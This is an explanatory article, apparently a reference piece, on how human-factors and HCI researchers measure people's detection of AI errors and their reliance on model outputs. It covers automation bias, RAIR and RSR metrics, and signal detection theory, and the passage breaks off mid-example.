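# Measuring how people detect and recover from AI errors

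## What happens when a person meets a model's mistake

AI models sometimes give people wrong outputs. Researchers in psychology, human–computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) measure whether people notice these mistakes, correct them or pass them on. Many recent studies concern large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to answer requests in natural language. Others concern AI agents, models that carry out a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or code editor. A model's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong, does not by itself predict the damage, because damage also depends on whether the reader catches the mistake. A mistake that takes a few minutes to fix can affect a budget or a diagnosis if nobody notices it.

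### From exposure to recovery

Suppose a manager at a bus company asks an AI assistant to summarise a 60-page report on the fleet. The report gives the year's rise in repair costs as 4%, but the summary gives it as 14%. The other figures in the summary are right. The manager must send the board a memo by the end of the afternoon.

The first stage is exposure, when the person sees the error. A manager who skims past a wrong figure in a model's summary of bus fleet costs has not misjudged anything, and a study that counts that manager as fooled measures reading habits as much as judgement. The next stage is suspicion, the sense that something is off. It requires a point of comparison, such as last year's accounts or a remark elsewhere in the summary that most of the buses are new. Suspicion becomes detection when the manager recognises that the output is wrong, and localisation is finding where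 the error lies. Detection and localisation nearly coincide when a single number is clearly wrong, but if four cost categories don't add up to the stated total, the manager can detect an error without knowing which of the five figures is wrong.

Correcting the error takes more than detecting it, because the manager must open the report to find the right figure. The manager must also check the repair, since an assistant asked to fix the number may return another wrong one, or change the table but leave 14% in the closing paragraph. Recovery is complete once a correct figure has replaced the wrong one and the final result is right. Deleting the sentence would keep the error out of the memo, but the board would then learn nothing about repair costs.

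A failure at any of these stages can let the error propagate, meaning it survives in the person's decision, document or later work. The stages do not always happen in order, since a reader who compares every number with the source can detect an error without first suspecting one. Separating them still helps anyone trying to reduce the damage. A warning banner might make a reader suspicious but not help them find the right figure, and a study that records only the finished memo cannot show whether the reader failed to suspect the error or failed to correct it.

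Errors can also propagate through memory, with no document involved. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed participants a video of an accident between a car and a pedestrian, then gave them an AI-generated summary that was accurate for some and misleading for others. Khusainov (2026), in the Russian medical outlet *Medical Insider*, reports that 83.6% of those given the accurate summary identified the key detail on a later memory test, against 44.8% of those given the misleading one. The effect held whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written the text. Part of the gap may come from the accurate summary refreshing people's memories. Even so, over half of the misled group got the detail wrong, although they had watched the event themselves, unlike the manager who read the fleet report.

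### Reliance, trust and the ways they go wrong

Reliance means acting on a model's output. The manager relies on the summary by typing 14% into the memo. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) stresses that reliance is an action, and so directly observable, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the review's account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often keep people from acting in line with their trust. A manager who distrusts the assistant may still copy the figure with ten minutes left, and one who trusts it may reject a number that looks absurd. A trust questionnaire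 is therefore a poor substitute for counting the errors people accepted.

Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and underreliance is rejecting a correct one. Rejecting or changing a correct output is called a false alarm. A manager who "corrected" the summary to 4% would have raised one if the report's figure had really been 14%. Both overreliance and underreliance have long occurred in industry. Lee and See describe the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew relied on a faulty navigation system while the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

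The same group of people can both reject good advice and follow bad advice. In one of the experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025), participants followed an automated aid's recommended manoeuvres 75.3% of the time when the aid was right and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore had some ability to tell good advice from bad.

Researchers disagree about what counts as appropriate reliance. Some judge it by overall performance, so if a machine is right 99% of the time and its operator 50%, the operator should always follow the machine. Schemmer and colleagues prefer to judge case by case, so that appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. They argue that if a machine's mistakes follow no pattern, a person cannot pick them out and does best to follow whichever of the two is better on average. If some mistakes are systematic, a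 person may learn to spot them, and the pair can then outperform either one alone. This argument fits advice that a person can assess only by judgement. The reader of a summary can also check it against the original report, and can find even a patternless error that way, such as 14% in place of the report's 4%.

Automation research also divides people's errors by how the machine misled them. Linda Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA, defines an error of commission as following an automated directive without verifying it or despite contrary evidence. An error of omission is missing a problem because the automated aid failed to flag it. Copying 14% into the memo is an error of commission. If the fleet report also warned that thirty buses had failed a brake inspection, and the manager didn't mention the brakes because the summary left this out, that would be an error of omission. Confusingly,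 writers on LLMs also use "omission" for the model's own error. *Every(bot) Makes Mistakes* (2026), a paper on chatbot design, lists omissions and fabricated content among the forms a chatbot's error can take. A model's omission can lead to a human one, and it is hard to catch because nothing in the text looks suspicious. Model omissions may also be common. When Sim and colleagues had LLMs summarise videos, most of the summaries left out the most central event.

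### Planted errors, natural errors and ground truth

To measure how people respond to a model's mistakes, researchers need mistakes for them to encounter. One of their two sources is the planted error, a known mistake that they put into an output before a participant sees it. A planted error can be small. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changed "a 2.25× speed-up" in a manuscript to 2.5× and left the original value in the results, so that a close reader could find the contradiction. The reviewers in that study were models, but the method works equally well on people. Other planted errors create no obvious contradiction, like the "silent defects" in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which programmers could find only by inspecting code closely, reasoning about the requirements or running extra tests.

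A natural error is a mistake the model made by itself. Studies of natural errors show people the mistakes that models really produce, at the rate and in the form they occur, but researchers have less control over what each participant sees. Different participants may meet different errors, some may meet none, and someone has to check the outputs to establish which were wrong. If the check misses a mistake, the study records that output as correct and counts a participant's objection to it as a false alarm. Planting errors avoids this problem, but it may test people on errors unlike those they would meet at work, or on far more of them.

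Both methods depend on ground truth, the standard by which researchers decide whether an output is right or wrong. The manager's change from 14% to 4% is a recovery if the report gives 4% and a false alarm if it gives 14%, so researchers can't classify the edit without checking the report. A source document can serve as ground truth for a summary, a set of tests for a program, and a panel of specialists for a diagnosis. These standards are not equally reliable, since specialists disagree and tests have gaps. Any error in the ground truth carries over into a study's figures on human error.

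### Automation research before language models

Concern about people checking machines predates LLMs by decades. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch for trouble. The central irony was that companies install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does so faster, the operator cannot verify its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they look acceptable. The skills needed to take over also fade with disuse. Bainbridge added that a good automatic controller can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously". Where people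 must check a computer's decisions in detail, Bainbridge recommended that the computer use methods and a pace they can follow, even if that makes it less efficient.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary. Use is voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the people left in charge. This last category helps correct the habit of blaming the user. If an employer allows five minutes to approve a long document, an unchecked error may reflect that time limit as much as the reader's care.

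Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their co-workers studied the problem in the laboratory. They called it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. In one experiment for the NASA report, 80 students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched gauges and a map. A hundred events required a response. Half the students had a monitoring aid that alerted them to events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. The researchers set the aid to miss six events and to give a wrong directive on six others.

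Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six silent events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Only one student followed none of them, and 23.1% followed all six. The aided students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, below the true figure of 94%, so their overreliance is hard to explain simply as too much confidence in a machine.

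Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, reported that people without an aid outperformed people with one on a monitoring task. The NASA report's fuller results show that aided students did better overall, averaging 88.67 correct responses over all hundred events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, the averages were 83.03 and 71.85. The aid changed which errors people made and, at this error rate, reduced the number of errors. A less accurate aid could have increased it.

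### What language models changed

In Skitka's simulator, a check took only a glance at an instrument that was always right. Checking the fleet summary means searching 60 pages, and checking a legal argument or a piece of code may take training that the reader lacks. The time, effort and knowledge needed to check an LLM's output vary enormously across its uses. The cues that might prompt a check are also weaker. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that models present fabricated content in the same fluent and often confident language as facts, so readers may mistake fluency for reliability.

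LLM outputs are also long and often partly right, so the older measurements don't fit them well. Those measurements suit advice that a person either follows or ignores, such as a cockpit directive. A two-page answer may contain fifty sound statements and one bad one, and a reader can adopt its structure, reject its conclusion and copy a single sentence. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who accepts a model's argument for option A but then chooses B has relied on the model. They suggest measuring how much of an output people adopt at several levels, for instance by comparing a person's draft with the final text sentence by sentence and paragraph by paragraph.

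Follow-up questions add another complication because they remove the single moment of decision that earlier experiments assumed. An early suggestion can influence everything the user asks afterwards, and by the end of a conversation it may be impossible to tell which ideas came from the user and which from the model. Follow-ups also let the user question the model's claims. The bus manager, for example, could ask where in the report the 14% comes from. But the answer comes from the same model that made the mistake, and it helps only if the manager then checks the page.

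Some questions people ask LLMs, such as those about careers and relationships, have no ground truth to show which advice was correct. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues would judge reliance by its outcome, such as whether the person reached their goal, measured days or weeks later if necessary. But good outcomes can follow bad advice, and a later result has many causes besides the conversation. Their proposal to record checking behaviour, such as clicks on sources and follow-up questions, partly avoids this problem. It could show that a manager copied a figure without looking at the report. If the figure was correct, a comparison with ground truth would reveal no error, even though the manager would have copied a wrong one just as readily.

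## Counting how often people accept right and wrong outputs

The most basic way to score a person who works with a model is to sort every output by whether it was right and whether the person accepted it.

| | Person accepts | Person rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Output is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| Output is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate rejection |

Some studies reduce these four cells to an agreement rate, the share of all outputs that the person accepts. An agreement rate cannot measure overreliance, because it counts accepted errors together with accepted right answers. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, give the example of ten yes-or-no recommendations, seven of them right. One person accepts the seven right ones and rejects the rest. Another accepts all three wrong ones and only four of the right ones. Both have an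 agreement rate of 70%, but the first gets ten answers right and the second gets four. Agreement also rises when a model improves, even if its users get no better at catching errors. A person who accepts 95% of right outputs and 60% of wrong ones will agree with a model 84.5% of the time if 70% of its outputs are right, and 91.5% if 90% are.

Measuring acceptance rates separately for right and wrong outputs avoids this problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 13 reported a rate of overreliance and eight reported a rate of underreliance.

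Trust questionnaires are a poor guide to what people do, and they measure trust in the system as a whole rather than in single outputs. Someone can reasonably trust a model that is right 95% of the time and still accept every one of its errors. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, and two groups gave the AI almost the same trust ratings, 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7. But the group that also saw explanations switched from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one in 38.9% of cases, compared with 29.6% for the other group.

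### Answering before seeing the advice

Acceptance rates don't show what the person would have answered alone. A doctor who accepts a model's wrong diagnosis may have given up the right one or been about to make the same mistake. Schemmer and colleagues argue that this difference matters ethically because the AI led the doctor to the error only in the first case.

Most researchers therefore ask participants for their own answer before showing them the model's. The design comes from research on human advice, where it is called the judge–advisor system. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), each trial began with a profile of an individual. Participants chose between two predictions about that individual and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then saw the AI's prediction with an explanation, and had to pick out the features the explanation highlighted to show that they had read it. Finally,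 they made a second prediction and rated their confidence again. Raees and Papangelis found designs of this type in 20 of the 22 studies they examined.

With two answers from each person, researchers can count changes of mind:

Switch fraction = switches to the model's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the model's

For numerical estimates they can also measure how far a person moved:

Weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|

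If a pathologist estimates that 30% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, sees a model's estimate of 50% and settles on 40%, the weight of advice is 10 ÷ 20, or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average of 0.51 for pathology experts making such estimates. The calculation left out cases where the first estimate matched the advice, because they would require dividing by zero. The experts moved towards the AI's estimate both when this improved their own and when it made it worse, and the weight of advice does not distinguish between these cases. The formula also gives the same score to a move away from the advice as to an equal move towards it.

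### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

*Should I Follow AI-based Advice?* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed two measures to separate helpful changes of mind from harmful ones. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person's initial answer was wrong and the model was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person's initial answer was right and the model was wrong.

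RAIR = wrong first answers changed to the model's right answer ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

RSR = right first answers kept against the model's wrong answer ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

Both measures range from 0 to 1, and a person who always knew whether to believe the model would score 1 on each. Suppose someone makes 200 yes-or-no decisions with a model that is right in 140 of them.

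| | Person first right | Person first wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (140) | 100 | 40, of which 26 move to the right answer |
| Model wrong (60) | 30, of which 18 hold firm | 30 |

RAIR is 26 ÷ 40, or 0.65, and RSR is 18 ÷ 30, or 0.60. Together they use only 70 of the 200 decisions, omitting the 100 in which the person and the model both began right and the 30 in which both began wrong. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these on purpose, because if the two agree from the start and the answer stays the same, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the model. They regard it as collaboration more than reliance if both were wrong and the person then finds the right answer.

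The exclusion makes sense for studying persuasion, but an employer who wants to know how many errors will reach customers needs to count the shared mistakes too. If the person keeps every answer that the model confirms, they let through 42 of the model's 60 mistakes, or 70%, because the 30 shared mistakes are added to the 12 cases in which the person gave way. An RSR of 0.60 might suggest that the figure is only 40%, because it leaves out the shared mistakes.

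RSR can also be based on few cases. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, first alone and then with an LLM system that cites its sources. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, with a RAIR of 64.3% and an RSR of 64.6%. But only 48 of the 736 decisions involved a right first answer followed by wrong advice, so the 95% confidence interval for RSR runs from 51.0% to 78.4%. The physicians changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, but only 17 of these count against RSR. The system's advice was right in the other six cases, so neither measure includes them.

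Both rates in this study also differed sharply depending on whether physicians thought the cited sources supported the system's answer. When they saw support, RAIR was 76.9% and RSR was 34.8%. When they saw none, RAIR was 34.0% and RSR was 92.0%. The overall RSR of about 65% therefore hides the fact that physicians usually resisted wrong answers that seemed unsupported but often accepted those that seemed well sourced. The two RSR figures are based on only 23 and 25 decisions. The difference also doesn't prove that the citations changed anyone's mind, since physicians who already found an answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously.

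Neither measure accounts for how confident the person was initially. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials in which participants' first answers differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting the AI's answer. A RAIR of 0.65 is therefore less impressive if people were guessing than if they were certain.

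### Comparing the measures on the same decisions

*Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) lists a dozen measures of reliance and the limits of each. Several of these measures give very different results for the 200 decisions above, if we again assume that the person keeps every answer the model confirms.

| Measure | Calculation | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 168 ÷ 200 | 84% | Mixes right and wrong acceptances |
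| Acceptance of right outputs | 126 ÷ 140 | 90% | Leaves out the first answer |
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | 42 ÷ 60 | 70% | Leaves out the first answer |
| Switch fraction | 38 ÷ 70 | 54% | Counts good and bad switches alike |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | 44 ÷ 70 | 63% | Leaves out cases of initial agreement |
| RAIR | 26 ÷ 40 | 65% | Uses 40 decisions |
| RSR | 18 ÷ 30 | 60% | Uses 30 decisions |

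Campagner and colleagues object that RAIR and RSR use only part of the sample, which widens their margins of error. They propose replacing RSR with an odds ratio for automation bias, which compares how often wrong advice overturns a right answer with how often the person resists, and uses the total number of decisions. The improvement is smaller than it looks because the same 30 cases determine the result. In the example, the ratio is (12 ÷ 188) ÷ (18 ÷ 182), or 0.65, which is almost the same as 12 ÷ 18.

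The medical data from Campagner and colleagues give a stronger reason to look beyond agreement. They re-analysed four studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw AI advice and decided again. Final agreement with the AI was 0.71 among 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 0.72 among seven orthopaedists looking for spinal fractures on X-rays. But the radiologists had changed their decisions in only 6% of cases, compared with 24% for the orthopaedists. Campagner and colleagues also calculated an influence index, which measures how much chance-adjusted agreement between doctor and AI rises after the doctor sees the advice. It was zero for the knee scans and 0.27 for the X-rays. The radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI 80%, so they would have agreed often without any advice. The X-ray figures are less certain because they come from only 12 images.

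Combining everything into one score creates new problems. Campagner and colleagues define "appropriate influence" as the extent to which advice makes reliance more appropriate than chance would. For the X-rays, this score was −0.22, worse than chance, although the odds of a correct diagnosis doubled after the advice. One reason may be that cases where the doctor and the AI were both right raise the score only if the doctor also became more confident.

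### How answering first may change behaviour

Schoeffer and colleagues warn that asking people for a first answer may make them stick to it. They add that in many real decisions, people don't form an independent answer before seeing the AI's. For example, few managers would write their own summary of a 60-page fleet report before opening the model's. If committing to an answer makes people more stubborn, laboratory studies will overstate RSR and understate RAIR.

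The evidence is mixed on whether answering before seeing the AI's answer helps people. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) calls the effect unclear, but cites a large study by Green and Chen in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Schoeffer and colleagues re-analysed an image-classification experiment by Tejeda and co-workers and found that participants who answered first accepted fewer of the AI's answers, which brought their acceptance rate closer to the AI's accuracy of 59.1%. But their final accuracy fell, so they had not become better at choosing which answers to reject.

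The main reason to ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is that researchers otherwise cannot tell whether the AI persuaded them or they would have given the same answer anyway. Tejeda and co-workers tried to avoid this problem with a statistical model that estimates how much people rely on an AI without asking them to answer first. Researchers can also directly compare people who answer before seeing the AI's answer with people who see it first, as Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) do in *Not All Trust is the Same*. An RSR from an answer-first study may be too high for people who have not already committed to an answer.

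### Scoring long answers

For long texts that are only partly right, one solution is to count the errors inside them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, planted 11 errors in an LLM's summary of a scientific article and 20 in its suggestions for a trip to Copenhagen. They scored the texts that 77 participants produced with its help:

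Share of errors retained = planted errors in the final text ÷ all planted errors

A participant whose summary still contained three of the 11 errors would score 0.27. Another task, ranking 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert, had no separate errors to count. So Liu and colleagues measured how far each ranking was from an expert ranking, and compared each participant's result when using the LLM with their result without it. They then rescaled the differences so that the lowest in the sample became 0 and the highest became 1.

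Graded scores show how much of the damage a person prevented, but they have several limitations. A participant who drops a paragraph gets the same credit as one who finds and corrects the error in it, so a very short summary can score well. A wrong ticket price counts as much as an attraction in the wrong city. The share of errors retained also leaves out false alarms, so a participant who deleted half the accurate statements would not score any worse. The rescaled ranking scores depend on who took part, so a 0.5 in one sample is not comparable with a 0.5 in another. For the trip plans, GPT-4 did the counting, so any mistakes it made affected the scores.

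Researchers can also divide a task into steps and score reliance at each one. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) did this for the intermediate steps of fact-checking. Participants who relied appropriately at these steps performed about equally well in every version of the workflow. Scoring each step can show where a person went wrong, but only if each step has an answer that researchers can check.

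### Higher accuracy without better judgement

A simpler test is whether people get more answers right with the model than without it. Schoeffer and colleagues show how this can mislead. Suppose a person cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts a share A of them at random. If a share p of the recommendations is right, the expected accuracy on yes-or-no questions is:

Accuracy = A × p + (1 − A) × (1 − p)

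When 70% of recommendations are correct, accuracy is 50% for someone who accepts half of them at random and 66% for someone who accepts 90% at random. An interface that only made people accept more recommendations would therefore raise accuracy and look like a success.

Two changes can produce the same gain in accuracy through opposite behaviour. For example, if seven of ten recommendations are right, one person might accept only three of the right ones and reject the rest, including all three wrong ones, which gives six right answers. Another might accept everything except one right recommendation and also get six answers right. Both have the same accuracy score, although the first person caught every error and the second caught none.

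Reporting RAIR and RSR together partly solves the problem, since indiscriminate acceptance raises RAIR but lowers RSR. Someone who switches in a fixed share of disagreements, whoever is right, has a RAIR and an RSR that add up to 1. The sum is 1.25 in the worked example and 1.29 for the physicians in the dermatology study. The hotel-review participants who saw no explanations had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, a sum of 1.01. They switched in 29.6% of disagreements when the AI was right and 28.1% when it was wrong, so they seem to have mostly kept their own answers, whatever the quality of the advice. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the high RSR as a sign that these participants could recognise wrong advice. Even a sum above 1 does not prove that people judged the advice well. If people are less sure of their answers when they are wrong, they may give those answers up more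 readily without examining the advice.

For studies without a first answer, Schoeffer and colleagues propose a score called Q, which compares a person's accuracy with the worst and best possible for the number of recommendations accepted:

Q = (actual accuracy − worst possible) ÷ (best possible − worst possible)

A person who accepts seven of ten recommendations, when seven of the ten are right, can end up with anything from 40% to 100% accuracy. An accuracy of 80% is two-thirds of the way through that range, which gives a Q of 0.67. Accepting seven at random gives 58% accuracy on average and a Q of 0.3, not 0, so a reader needs to know the chance level before judging the score.

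Schemmer and colleagues use a stricter test, which requires the person and the model together to do better than either does alone. The worked example just passes, with 72% accuracy for the pair, 65% for the person and 70% for the model. In small studies, a pair can pass this test by luck. Schoeffer and colleagues calculate that someone who accepts seven of ten recommendations at random has an 18.3% chance of being more accurate than a model that is right on seven of the ten.

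Accuracy still matters, and people can improve theirs by blindly following a model that is far better than they are. But they then provide no check on its errors, and their accuracy will drop if the model gets worse. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore compares people with an ideal decision-maker facing the same task. It separates the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell when the AI is right or wrong. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, makes a similar division with d′, a measure of discernment, and c, a measure of general readiness to accept.

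## Models that separate discernment from readiness to accept

A person can catch more of a model's errors by getting better at recognising them or by rejecting more outputs overall. Signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

### Evidence and a threshold

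In signal detection theory, each output gives its reader some evidence that it is wrong, such as an odd figure or an unfamiliar citation. Wrong outputs give stronger evidence on average than correct ones, but the two ranges overlap heavily because some errors look plausible and some true statements look strange. The reader sets a threshold, known as the criterion, and rejects any output whose evidence exceeds it.

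Rejecting a wrong output counts as a hit, and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold for rejection produces more of both. To get more hits and fewer false alarms, the reader needs better evidence, which might come from expertise or from opening the source document.

Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the standard formulas:

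d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Discernment, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from wrong outputs and the average from right ones. It is 0 for a reader who rejects both kinds of output at the same rate. Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those averages. It is positive for a reader who leans towards accepting outputs and negative for one who leans towards rejecting them.

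The sign of c depends on what researchers treat as the signal. If they count right advice as the signal and acceptance as the response, d′ stays the same but c changes sign. Some authors also leave out the minus sign in the formula, as Stanislaw and Todorov note, so readers need to check each paper's definition before comparing values of c.

Suppose two reviewers each check the same 100 outputs, 30 of them wrong.

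| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Right outputs rejected | 7 of 70 | 28 of 70 |
| Hit rate | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| c | +0.51 | −0.51 |
| Outputs judged correctly | 81 | 69 |

Reviewer A has higher accuracy and Reviewer B catches more errors, but they are equally good at telling wrong outputs from right ones. Their results differ because Reviewer B needs less evidence to reject an output. If Reviewer A used the same threshold, the two would get the same results.

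A test made up only of wrong outputs cannot separate discernment from readiness to accept, because someone who rejected everything would get full marks. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) describes the equivalent mistake in memory research, where a person who claims to recognise every face scores 100% if the test contains only faces they have seen. An experiment with planted errors therefore needs to include correct outputs too, and to measure how often participants reject them.

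### How error rates and costs change the best threshold

Reviewer A is more accurate only because most of the outputs are right. If 70 of the 100 were wrong and both reviewers kept their hit and false-alarm rates, Reviewer B would judge 81 correctly and Reviewer A would judge 69 correctly.

Which reviewer is better also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In the original 100 outputs, Reviewer A misses 12 errors and raises 7 false alarms, while Reviewer B misses 3 and raises 28. Reviewer B does less harm overall if a missed error is more than about 2.3 times as harmful as a false alarm. At an error rate of 5%, a missed error would have to be more than 19 times as harmful.

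Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the threshold that gives the best average result. Measured from the midpoint, as in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, the formula is:

Best c = ln(β) ÷ d′

β = (share of right outputs ÷ share of wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a missed error)

For a reviewer with a d′ of 1.53, it gives these results:

| Error rate | Cost of a missed error | Best c | Errors caught | Right outputs rejected |
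|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Same as a false alarm | +0.55 | 59% | 9% |
| 30% | Ten times a false alarm | −0.95 | 96% | 57% |
| 5% | Same as a false alarm | +1.92 | 12% | 0.4% |
| 5% | Ten times a false alarm | +0.42 | 64% | 12% |

Reviewer A's threshold is close to the best one if both mistakes are equally harmful, but if missing an error is ten times as harmful as rejecting correct output, even Reviewer B rejects too little. The third row shows that a reviewer who misses seven errors in eight may still be making the best use of weak evidence. An interface that improves accuracy in an experiment with many errors could therefore reduce accuracy at work, where errors may be rarer.

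Landy gives the example of airport baggage screeners. Bombs are very rare, which favors demanding strong evidence, but missing one would do great harm, which favors acting on weak evidence. Landy adds that people choose thresholds badly when one possibility is much more likely than the other, so reviewers may not find the best threshold by themselves.

### When the formulas mislead

The formulas assume that the evidence follows normal curves of equal width for wrong and right outputs. The assumption of equal width is doubtful for LLM outputs, since some errors are obvious and others can't be detected from the text. Suppose the standard deviation of the evidence is twice as large for wrong outputs as for right ones. A reviewer with a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 10% would have a d′ of 1.64. By lowering the threshold, the same reviewer could move to 81% and 40%, and d′ would fall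 to 1.13 although the evidence had not changed.

Researchers cannot detect this problem from a single pair of rates, but they can test for it by asking people to rate how sure they are that each output is wrong. Each point on the rating scale is then a possible threshold with its own hit and false-alarm rates, and plotting these pairs produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve measures discernment without assuming equal widths. It equals the chance that a person shown one wrong and one right output would pick out the wrong one.

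Small samples are also a problem, because z has no finite value for a rate of 0 or 1. The most common remedy replaces a perfect hit rate with (n − 0.5) ÷ n, where n is the number of wrong outputs. If a participant sees only three wrong outputs, catching all three instead of two raises d′ by 0.54. *Interacting with fallible AI* (2025), in which participants saw wrong advice less often than right advice, used a Bayesian model to show how uncertain each estimate was.

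d′ depends on effort as well as ability. A reader who checks every figure against the source will have a higher d′ than an equally skilled colleague who does not, so a low score may reflect a lack of time.

### Changes of threshold without better discernment

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that changing how an AI presents its advice can shift people's threshold for rejecting it without much changing their discernment. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared a single combined recommendation with a display that broke the advice down and explained it. The AI was right in 75% of trials. With the more detailed display, participants followed right advice more often (77.4% against 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% against 43.8%). Calculated from these averages, discernment (d′) barely changed, from 0.31 to 0.38, while the threshold (c) rose from 0.31 to 0.56. Participants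 correctly accepted or rejected the advice in about 67% of trials, up from 62%, mostly because they accepted more advice and most of it was right.

The name on the advice may also affect how readily people accept it without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *The ChatGPT source cue shapes answer acceptance in a reasoning task* (2026), participants judged answers to problems on which intuition tends to mislead. They accepted 51.1% of right answers labelled "ChatGPT" and 47.4% of those labelled "Computer". For wrong answers that matched the intuition, the rates were 54.2% and 50.3%. Acceptance of both kinds of answer was therefore about four percentage points higher with the ChatGPT label, while d′ (discernment) was slightly below zero with either label. But the difference in c (readiness to accept) was not statistically significant.

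Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, compared aids that recommend an answer with an aid that only helps people examine the evidence. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked without AI. Three groups saw recommendations from GPT-4, which was right 70% of the time. Of these, one saw only the recommendation, one also saw an explanation, and one also had a tool for exploring other interpretations. A fifth group could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation, an approach Benk and Miller call hypothesis-driven.

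The five groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or d′. But compared with people working alone, the three groups with recommendations needed less evidence to report a theme, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34. The hypothesis-driven group's c differed by 0.09, which was not significant. Its members took 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 for those who saw only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller regard the lower threshold as a hidden bias that could, for example, lead a forensic analyst to accuse more innocent people. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The signal was a theme in the words, not an AI error, so the lower c does not show that people became readier to accept the AI's mistakes. People working alone were also very reluctant to report a theme (estimated c of 1.16), so the recommendations moved the others closer to neutral. Each participant completed only ten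 test trials, too few to rule out modest differences in discernment.

Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, because knowledge of the task predicted d′ but not c. This result does not show that recommendations shifted both groups' thresholds equally. The participants were also members of the public, not professional analysts.

### Following the AI too often or in the wrong cases

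Signal detection theory scores the decision to accept or reject an AI's answer, but a person who rejects it still needs a better one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* treats each disagreement as a choice between the person's own answer and the AI's. It distinguishes the loss caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases.

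Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI is right on 60. Always following the AI gives 60 right answers and always ignoring it gives 40, so the baseline is the better of these, 60. Suppose also that clues in the questions show that the AI is 90% likely to be right in 40 cases, 60% likely in 30 and 20% likely in the other 30. An ideal decision-maker who understood the clues would follow the AI in the first 70 cases and ignore it in the other 30, getting 78 answers right on average.

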